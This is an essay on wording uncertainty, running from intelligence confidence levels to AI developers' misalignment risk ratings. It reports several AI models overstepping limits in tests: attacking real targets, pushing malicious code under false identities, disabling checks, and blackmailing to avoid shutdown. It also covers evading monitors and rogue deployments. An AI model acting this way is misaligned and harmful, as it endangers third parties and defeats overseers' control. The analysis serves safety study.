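The most candid account of the US system is a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI, which draws on information up to April 2019. It argues that confidence levels should be refined or replaced. Most agencies had settled on "high", "moderate" (or "medium") and "low", but they used different criteria for each level. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Two agencies that agreed on the facts could therefore rate the same evidence differently, one as "moderate" and the other as "low".

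Analysts also appeared to default to "moderate" for most reports. This is understandable, because an analyst who chooses "high" may be blamed if the judgment is wrong, and one who chooses "low" may be asked why they wrote the report. But when most reports have the same level, readers learn almost nothing from it about any one report.

Senior readers were also confused, particularly when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. In response to their complaints, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered in 2013 that the most senior products not combine the two in one sentence, and the 2015 directive extended the rule. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018.

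The university's researchers suspected that the concept itself was the problem, because the factors that make an event look probable are largely the ones that make analysts confident. In an invented example, they considered "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" plausible with moderate confidence, but called the same forecast with "almost certainly" and low confidence nonsensical, presumably because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty about a rare event.

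The argument is good, but it doesn't apply equally at both ends of the scale. An analyst with little information about Sylvania could still write that it will almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow, because invasions are rare. The invented Model B was similarly judged "very unlikely" to be scheming, with low confidence, based on a single test that the model had recognised. That test can't support so strong a probability by itself. The judgment makes sense only if its author has another reason to think scheming is rare, and the author should give that reason.

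The authors set out four options and invited colleagues to choose among them:

- *Reinforce* the levels, with common criteria that the agencies develop together and test before adopting.
- *Refine* them, by rebuilding a concept that came from statistics so that it suits qualitative evidence.
- *Replace* them with another way to express uncertainty.
- *Do nothing*.

Reinforcement would be the easiest to carry out, and clearer criteria might reduce the drift to "moderate". But it depends on the concept being sound, which the authors doubted. AI developers have a freer choice because they have no established habits to undo. They could define the confidence levels before anyone uses them, which the US agencies failed to do.

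The probability scale also has critics. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This overstates the precision the scale requires, because only the two outermost bands are that narrow and "likely" spans 25 points. The reported neglect is more worrying, because analysts kept writing "likely" and "unlikely", often without using the scale, and readers could not tell which uses followed it.

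### "Low confidence" and the origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 brought these terms to a much larger audience. According to ODNI's 2021 *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, all the agencies considered both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory incident plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured the natural explanation with low confidence, and one agency favoured the laboratory explanation with moderate confidence.

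ProPublica reported that the FBI favoured a laboratory origin for COVID-19 with moderate confidence, and that the Department of Energy had since come to the same view with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) explained that the CIA based this judgement on the whole of the evidence, but that "low confidence" suggested the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The CIA did not change its view because of new intelligence.

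People can easily misread such a judgment. Some will take "low confidence" to mean "probably false", though the CIA judged a laboratory origin more probable than a natural one. Others will drop the qualifier and keep the conclusion. The title of a White House web page, *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*, presents the question as settled, though the agencies disagreed and the CIA had low confidence in its own answer.

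The wording contributed to the problem. In the 2021 summary, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. This combines confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which the directive forbids, and "most likely" isn't one of its seven terms. The phrase ranks the explanations without indicating how far apart they are, so the agencies might have meant 51% or 80%. If each agency had given a probability band for both explanations and stated its confidence in a separate sentence, readers could have seen whether the agencies disagreed widely or were divided over a near tie. A report that a model was "most likely" role-playing would be just as unclear about how probable that explanation was.

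### The same terms applied to AI

British officials already use the yardstick for AI, though mainly to assess what people will do with it rather than what aims a model might have of its own. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published such assessments since January 2024. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027".

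By the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, which is large enough for a careful organisation to prepare for. But the assessment then states, with no probability term, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Someone who read only that sentence would miss the chance of about one in four to one in three that it was wrong. Defining probability terms doesn't help much if the surrounding sentences are worded as certainties.

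Five of the six key judgments in the same assessment contain "almost certainly". Some of them were very unlikely to be wrong, such as the judgment that AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective. The forecast about fully automated attacks is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong, although people would have to agree on what counts as "advanced" before they could test it. NCSC also left out the confidence ratings that PHIA recommends, so readers can't tell which judgments rest on classified reporting and which on informed guesswork.

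The terms can also change when estimates are reported to the public. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the yardstick, that means about 80% to 90%. The headline of *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) used "likely", which means about 55% to 75%. The agency's own press office instead made the claim stronger by leaving out the probability term. The full headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

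## How misalignment findings are worded today

AI developers rate the danger from their own models in much the same words as British officials use, but they have no equivalent of the officials' published table defining those words. Anthropic's reports show the effects of this gap most clearly, because the company has rated roughly the same danger several times since October 2025 and changed its rating in August 2026.

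### Anthropic's ratings up to July 2026

The danger is that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, and makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might tamper with safety research, for instance, or copy itself to computers outside the developers' control. Anthropic at first called this "sabotage" and now calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

| Date | Models | Rating |
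|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
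| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The first rating came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer, using evidence Anthropic (2025) had gathered mostly before 20 August. They were "moderately confident" that the models had no consistent, dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explained "very low but not negligible" in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by quoting the report's statement that the models posed no "significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also undefined. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says the team chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" would have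 promised more rigour than the field can offer.

The February rating rested on similar grounds. Anthropic did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence, and it also relied on monitoring, security controls and audits. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it had written the report because it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds, and ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company announced a new series of reports that would "quantify risk". The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covered several dangers and again rated the risk of sabotage "very low".

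In April, Anthropic's wording became comparative, describing the risk as "higher than for previous models." Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. It judged that neither behavior made serious harm much more likely. The comparison is useful even without definitions because it gives the direction of the change, but it doesn't give the size. If "very low" means anything under 1 in 1,000, the risk could have risen tenfold and still been described as "very low."

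Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, called the alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The mismatch was probably a simple slip, but without definitions of the two terms, a reader who noticed it could not have used the evidence to tell which rating was wrong.

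On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. It gave Opus 5 the same grade and compared it to older models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 5*.

### The change of August 2026

Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic published its second full risk report and raised the rating to "low". In September, it explained the change again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The new rating reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company added that its arguments "likely still supported" a lower rating.

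The model had not changed in those three weeks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic had called the risk from Fable 5 "very low" in July. The August report also covered Model 2, which the company uses internally and has no plans to release, but Anthropic did not cite it as the reason.

The most important incident probably occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it from a security specialist's point of view. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug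 fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

When Anthropic published its report, it had not yet seen the transcripts. It knew that its model had attacked other people's systems, but not what had led up to the attacks. It therefore had good reason to trust its earlier arguments less, and could not yet say how much worse the danger was.

Much of this disappeared in the press accounts:

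- Axios reported that Anthropic had raised the rating "citing recent cybersecurity incidents", and did not mention uncertainty as the reason.
- SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gave the same cause but pointed to different incidents, three attacks by Anthropic's models during the company's own tests. It also wrote that the models had a "very low" *chance* of causing such situations, although Anthropic was grading risk, not probability alone.
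- The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* came closest. It quoted the stated reason and concluded that the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Even the last account is slightly wrong, because the incidents were new evidence about how far to trust Anthropic's arguments, and perhaps also about how dangerous the models are. None of the outlets was unreasonable. Anthropic had used one word to mean two things, and each outlet kept the part that its readers would find easiest to follow.

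### Did the likelihood rise or the confidence fall?

A reader who knows only that the rating went from "very low" to "low" could take this to mean that Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more probable, or that it thinks the probability is about the same but is less confident in its estimate. A higher probability calls for stronger safeguards, while a less certain estimate calls first for better tests, though a cautious company might want both.

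Confidence in the arguments and the likelihood of catastrophe are not fully separate, because doubt about the arguments is a reason to think catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 10% if they are not. If Anthropic is 99% sure of its arguments, it should put the overall chance at about 0.2%. If an incident lowers its confidence to 90%, that estimate should rise to about 1.1%, even though the arguments themselves have not changed.

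Anthropic may have reasoned like this, or it may have kept its estimate and moved up a grade to be safe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduces the main steps of the argument. The covered risk is first rated "very low" and then raised to "low" in "an abundance of caution", which sounds more like a safety margin than a new estimate. A safety margin is a decision about how to act under doubt, so readers who wanted to know what the evidence showed would have to subtract it.

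Anthropic treated two other ratings in the same report differently. The first covers the danger that AI will speed up research, including AI research, faster than society can cope with. Anthropic kept this rating at "low" but wrote, in a passage that Axios quotes, that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The second covers help with known chemical and biological weapons. After discovering that filters meant to block such help had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, Anthropic decided, as The Next Web reports, that the risk it had called "very low" in February had really been "low".

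Lower confidence raised one rating and left another unchanged, while a newly discovered fact raised a third. All four dangers in the report ended up rated "low". The climate panel uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence, so it can show which of the two a doubt has changed. With two scales, Anthropic could have written that the risk was still very low and that its confidence had dropped from moderate to low.

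Anthropic's staff disagreed about which word to use. The company let an instance of its Claude model review the draft with access to internal discussions, and according to that review, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Some of them presumably disagreed about how great the danger was, but because the words were not defined, two colleagues with the same estimate could also have argued for different ones.

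### The claims beneath the rating

Under the overall rating, the August report has eight numbered claims, most with their own graded word. It starts by defining risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards are applied. Anthropic divides this risk into risk from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards.

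| Claim | Grade | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Probably right for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Reasonable, if only catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 | Probably right, but weakly argued |
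| 5. Safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Sceptical |
| 6. Safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Disagrees |
| 7. The list of eight routes to catastrophe | Sufficient | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose | Low | Not obvious, but a fair guess |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to evade oversight without anyone noticing. The other claims depend heavily on Claim 1, which concerns these capabilities, because Anthropic often argues that it would have noticed any serious misalignment. Anthropic accepts that several claims would fail if Claim 1 did, so readers can't multiply the eight claims' probabilities as if they were independent.

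The grades also measure different things. "Unlikely" describes a likelihood, "low" describes an amount of expected harm, and "sufficient" describes the authors' view of their own thoroughness. Only Claim 4 includes a statement of confidence, and it is relative to Claim 3, which has no stated confidence level.

Mowshowitz has several objections to how Anthropic gets from its claims to its rating. The simplest is that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic also calls the risk from deliberately created misalignment "low" in Claim 8. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so Mowshowitz doesn't see how the arguments could support "very low" overall.

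Mowshowitz is right if each grade is a separate band, as on the US intelligence scale. But if Anthropic uses "low" the way the climate panel uses "likely", as a range that includes the stronger grade, then a "low" risk may also be very low and the sum can still work. Anthropic would have to publish its definitions to settle the point.

The objection to Claim 6 is more about evidence than wording. If a company has missed misalignment long enough for it to become widespread, it has probably not stopped the effects either, so even "somewhat likely" may be generous. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only from a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

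Mowshowitz agreed with most of the claims as guesses but was less reassured after reading them, because these were presumably the best arguments Anthropic could find and Mowshowitz had expected better ones. Mowshowitz's own rating would be at least "low" and possibly "medium". The disagreement is one grade, but there is no agreed definition of how large a grade is.

### What moved in September

In the September system card, a measurement rose but the wording stayed the same, the reverse of what happened in August. Anthropic uses LinuxArena, a test that includes hidden side tasks, to measure how often a model succeeds without the monitoring model catching it. Mythos 5.1 did so in 22% of attempts with its written reasoning switched off and in 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic acknowledged the improvement but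 concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining the oversight then in place, and it kept Claim 1 at "unlikely".

That conclusion may well be right, since the monitor had improved too. But a reader can't tell how far the figure would have to rise before "unlikely" became "about even".

Anthropic words its observations better than its ratings. In the same document, it reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with the checks disabled. The company puts a number on "rare" by adding that such cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The figure does not cover unmonitored traffic, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic sampled some categories at only 0.2% or less.

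The next step is weaker. Anthropic writes that the model took these actions to complete the user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own. This is an inference about the model's aims, but Anthropic gives no likelihood or confidence for it. The company was more careful in August about an unmonitored agent that had deleted a large number of computing jobs. It said it believed the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, and acknowledged that it had no record to check this against. According to ai.rud.is, such incident write-ups are far more useful than the risk labels because they are specific enough for someone to prove wrong. That seems right, but a board or a regulator still needs someone to combine the incidents into an overall assessment.

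### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR

Other organisations word their findings too differently for anyone to match them to Anthropic's grades. OpenAI has often reported rates. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of the model's answers with extended reasoning, compared with 4.8% for the older o3. An answer counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The figures show that the behaviour became less common, but not why it happened or how much harm it could do.

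OpenAI compares models with capability thresholds when deciding whether to release them. In August 2026, according to Axios, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" gives little information about probability, since it fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one. It works more like Kent's "possible", as a signal to prepare. It also shows that OpenAI treats the danger as present until someone proves otherwise.

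Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In its November 2025 safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the model had not reached the levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning the ability to plan around human control. Yet the model had scored almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently. A yes-or-no threshold is clear, and everyone can see when the answer changes, but a model just below the level gets the same result as one far below it.

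METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the report's central judgment is that in February and March 2026 the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

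Unlike Anthropic's ratings, this sentence divides the danger into means, motive and opportunity, so a critic can dispute each separately. The word "plausibly" is much harder to use because a reader might take it for a probability or for a grade of the evidence, as with the "weakly plausible" of Uuk and colleagues. A reader might also apply it equally to all three parts, even if the evidence for motive was much weaker than the evidence for opportunity.

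METR's wording is more finely graded elsewhere. It assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research for the September system card, where Anthropic published the findings. METR judged the model "likely" to be more capable than the public models of the time and "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It described other points as things it "tentatively" thought or "currently" suspected. This wording gives readers a sense of which judgments METR holds most firmly. But METR didn't explain how "tentatively", which expresses confidence, combines with "likely", which expresses likelihood.

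### Research papers and their headlines

Researchers writing outside the official reports usually describe experiments without rating overall risk, so their caveats matter more than any grades they give. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

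The paper stated its caveats prominently. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. They had deliberately closed off the harmless options, so the model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They had also placed the compromising facts close together, which may have suggested to the model that it should use them. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

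That comparison makes the finding more worrying, because it suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It also makes the finding less certain. The model's own behaviour determined which runs fell into each group, so something else about those runs may explain part of the gap.

Headlines either repeated the 96% blackmail rate or gave no number, as in TechCrunch's headline that most AI models, not only Claude, would resort to blackmail. Neither version is false about the experiment, but both omit that the scenario was built to leave no good option. A 96% rate in that scenario is compatible with a tiny rate in ordinary use, so readers who see only the figure learn almost nothing about the assistant in their own inbox. Defined probability terms would not have helped, because the number was already exact and the headlines needed to state the scenario.

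In a 2026 follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four further failures in simulations, in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results and coached whistleblowers. They mention near the top that all of this came from experimental scenarios, which makes that condition harder to overlook. They also describe the earlier models as blackmailing someone "to avoid being shut down". The blackmail is an observation, but the word "to" adds an inference about its purpose.

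### The criticism from the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, the fullest critique of this research, Summerfield and colleagues object to such phrasing. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers were excited when Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some thought she had made a new compound word. She may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later examined recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of his signing copied or responded to his trainers.

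The critics argue that research on scheming repeats three mistakes of ape-language research. It relies on striking anecdotes without establishing how common the behaviour is. It often lacks control conditions, meaning runs that differ only in the factor thought to cause the behaviour. It also uses verbs such as "pretend", "want" and "know", which explain a model's behaviour by mental states when they should only describe it. The critics add that many of the researchers already expect AI to be dangerous, much as many ape researchers hoped to find language.

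The objection about verbs bears most directly on calibrated wording. If a paper reports that a model "pretended" to be aligned, an accurate likelihood term can't fix the sentence, because the sentence gives an interpretation instead of the facts, as with McMahon's "evasive" driver.

Researchers can answer the other two objections, at least for the better studies. *Agentic Misalignment* reports rates from many runs of the scenario on each model, rather than anecdotes, and includes a control. When the team removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models refused to blackmail in all or nearly all runs. This supports the claim that the threat or the conflict made a difference. It doesn't show that the models valued their own survival, because a model playing a part in a story would also respond to changes in the plot.

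Even a single example, offered only as an "existence proof", is defensible when the behaviour could be catastrophic, because one clear case is enough to justify looking for more.

The July incident at the AI Security Institute weakens a common objection to all these experiments, that models misbehave only in invented scenarios. The targets were real, and the misbehavior occurred in ten of 122 runs, so the evidence is more than an anecdote. But the safeguards were off and the task was to hack, so the count cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. It is also unclear from the count whether Mythos 5 had an aim of its own or was pursuing the assigned challenge far past its limits.

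## The case for a shared vocabulary of defined terms

The easiest remedy for undefined grades is to borrow existing definitions. In 2024, Egg Syntax proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the climate panel's likelihood terms. The proposal applies mainly to position papers and writing for the public, and only where an author would already have used a word rather than a number.

### The argument for borrowing

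Egg Syntax compares AI safety to climate science, where controversy also mixes scientific disagreement, bad faith and honest confusion. Scientists who disagree can handle numerical ranges, and people who argue in bad faith don't care about the details. Egg Syntax suspects that most doubters are simply confused, so clearer wording would help them. For example, a listener who asks, "So you're saying AI will definitely kill everyone, right?" has mistaken a probability for a certainty, and a defined term could correct the mistake. A probability term won't help a listener who asks why an AI would suddenly become conscious and start hating people, because that listener misunderstands how the danger would arise.

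The panel's terms are an obvious choice for people who want to agree on a vocabulary without negotiating, and using them would keep wording consistent across fields. Egg Syntax also calls them "battle-tested", because climate scientists have used such terms for thirty years in a very public dispute and have refined those that proved unclear. That record is slightly weaker than it sounds, since the panel's three working groups had no common standard until 2010, when the meaning of "high confidence" also changed. AI researchers could still start from the corrected version.

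One commenter on the proposal compared the terms to a quarter-inch bolt, which is useless to a buyer whose quarter inch differs from the seller's. The problem is, if anything, worse with words, because the buyer will notice that the bolt doesn't fit, but two people who mean different things by "unlikely" may never find out.

Definitions would also let readers check the steps of an argument. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, and gave four lines of support. Experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests each made such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and a look at how it had trained these models each made it only "somewhat unlikely", a term that neither the climate panel nor the US agencies define.

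Four weaker grades can combine into a stronger one only if the lines of evidence are at least partly independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%. The combined probability is about 2% if the four lines are fully independent, but it stays near 20%, which is only "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale, if they all repeat the same information. Readers outside the company can't do even this rough calculation unless the terms are defined.

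### Which bands, and where the numbers go

Commenters also mentioned scales with separate bands. One reported that the British yardstick has spread well beyond intelligence work, because civil servants move between departments and security bodies often review documents before release. That commenter found it coarser than the panel's scale at the extremes and didn't know which would suit AI better. Another mentioned the writer Gwern, who labels essays with confidence tags from a list by Kesselman that also has separate bands.

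Egg Syntax leaned towards the panel's nested ranges, arguing that researchers will more often want to say that something is at least 66% probable than that it is 56–70% probable, and can just give the figures in the second case. This argument has some force for safety claims, because a company defending a release needs to state an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the panel's "very unlikely" sets one at 10%. But Egg Syntax then called the step from "likely" to "very likely" a difference in "confidence level", which is the confusion that the panel's separate scales for probability and confidence are supposed to prevent. If a careful advocate of the terms can make this mistake, people writing system cards in a hurry will make it too.

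The most useful suggestion in the discussion came from a commenter who proposed putting the figure in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)" for the chance that two fair coins show fewer than two heads. The choice of scale then matters less, because the reader doesn't need a table to interpret the word. The invented finding about 400 office tasks used this format when it gave the chance of a hidden aim as "unlikely (10–20%)". On the US scale the word should have been "very unlikely", but the figure still tells the reader which probability was meant. Egg Syntax agreed that brackets are often an improvement, and added that giving the number alone is best more often than not.

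Egg Syntax thought the strongest objection was that AI researchers sometimes need to express probabilities more extreme than the panel's terms allow. The panel calls everything below 1% "exceptionally unlikely", whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. Egg Syntax answered that authors should use numbers at such extremes, which seems right. They also need to say what the probability applies to, such as a single task or a day's work. If an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the event is exceptionally unlikely in any one task, but a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day should expect it about 100 times daily.

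### What an adapted format needs

The format set out here is based on the rules of the climate panel and the intelligence agencies, but is not itself an existing standard. It begins with a proposition precise enough to be true or false. "Mythos 5 is reckless" is too vague. A usable proposition names the model, the setting, the behaviour and the unit being counted, so that some observation could refute it.

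A likelihood term follows, with its range in brackets. The examples below use the US bands because separate bands are more informative than nested ones. The climate panel normally allows a likelihood only when confidence is high. The adapted format drops that condition because authors could otherwise say almost nothing about a model's aims, although some critics would prefer that they make no such claims.

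Confidence goes in a sentence of its own, as the US directive requires. Five criteria suit evidence from tests of AI models:

| Criterion | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of the test | Task, tools and stakes resemble the use in question | An artificial scene without harmless options |
| Replication | Similar results across models, prompts and teams | One model, one prompt, one team |
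| Controls | Comparison runs that differ only in the suspected cause | No comparison runs |
| Evaluation awareness | The model rarely suspects a test, or behaves the same when it does | The model often suspects a test and changes its behaviour |
| Independent access | Outsiders can examine transcripts, reasoning and training | Only the developer can |

The US agencies never agreed on what separated the levels of confidence, and most of their reports came to use "moderate". One way to avoid this is to ask how far the likelihood would move if the weakest of the five had an undetected flaw. Confidence is high if the likelihood would stay in its band, moderate if it might move to the next band, and low if it might move further. This is still a judgment, but a critic can dispute it by naming a flaw and estimating how far it would move the likelihood.

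Recommendations come last, in a separate section, where the author also states the costs and benefits behind them.

### What happened in July 2026

The hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders is a fair case for trying this format, because two organisations have studied the model's conduct in detail. On 23 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, published an alignment investigation, and Anthropic published its own assessment.

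Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it used false identities to push malicious code on an uninvolved developer, who did not accept it. All of this was observed, so a calibrated statement can present it as plain fact.

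Whether anyone came to harm is less certain, and AISI's wording on this point has hardened. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's August statement that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". By October, in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this had become "no real-world harm was caused". The August wording describes a search that found nothing, and the October wording asserts a fact. A calibrated version might be:

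> The July runs very likely (80–95%) did not cause anyone outside the test to lose data, money or access. Confidence in this judgment is moderate. Both ratings are illustrative.

The likelihood is high because AISI looked for harm and the most serious attempt failed, but it is below "almost certain" because victims don't always notice a loss. Confidence is moderate because AISI was judging the consequences of its own test. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR, whose independent review could raise that rating.

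### Why the model did it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the most serious case from a point just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from it. The investigators added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating in various ways that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

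About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. All 16 together should have made an explicit ban unnecessary, yet with them in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The four processes that Gupta and colleagues list as possible sources of such behaviour can serve as rival explanations. The ratings treat them as alternatives for the main cause, so the midpoints add up to 100%:

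| Main cause | Likelihood (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Unclear instructions led to a fair mistake about the limits of the exercise | Very unlikely (10–20%) |
| The model was playing a part in what it took to be fiction | Very unlikely (5–15%) |
| A trained habit of finishing the task overrode the evidence | Likely (60–75%) |
| The model was pursuing a goal of its own | Very unlikely (5–10%) |

Confidence in all four is low (illustrative) because the investigators relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could verify either. If these were misleading, the likelihoods could move by more than one band.

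Some evidence supports the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not instructed the models to avoid the internet. In the original incident, the summary that Mythos 5 was working from also described real people as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones before running their experiments, so they tested how the model behaves with a fair summary rather than the misleading one it had in the incident. But a model that had made an honest mistake should have stopped once the clarifications corrected it.

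The case for a trained habit rests largely on how poor the model's arguments were. The investigators catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the developer's open use of AI coding tools as a sign of staging, though many real developers use them. It argued that no proper exercise would involve attacking an outsider, so the developer had to be part of the exercise. In some answers it said the date, 2026, looked artificial. The investigators found no clearly invalid arguments for thinking the developer was real. Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task.

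Their experiment complicates that account slightly. The attack did not become rarer as the model's answers became more accurate, as it should have if the false belief had caused it. The bad arguments may have been excuses for something the model would have done anyway. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September, when it assessed a related incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. When the model saw signs that the internet was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. This also counts against the idea that it was only playing a part.

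Anthropic then searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. If the training runs it examined had directly rewarded the behaviour, one would expect it to have become more common over those runs, but it did not. The rating for the habit therefore stays at "likely" rather than "very likely".

The explanation that the model was pursuing a goal of its own gets the lowest rating because Anthropic found no sign of aims beyond the assigned task in the related incidents. Giving a figure of 1% or 2% would require better evidence than the model's account of itself.

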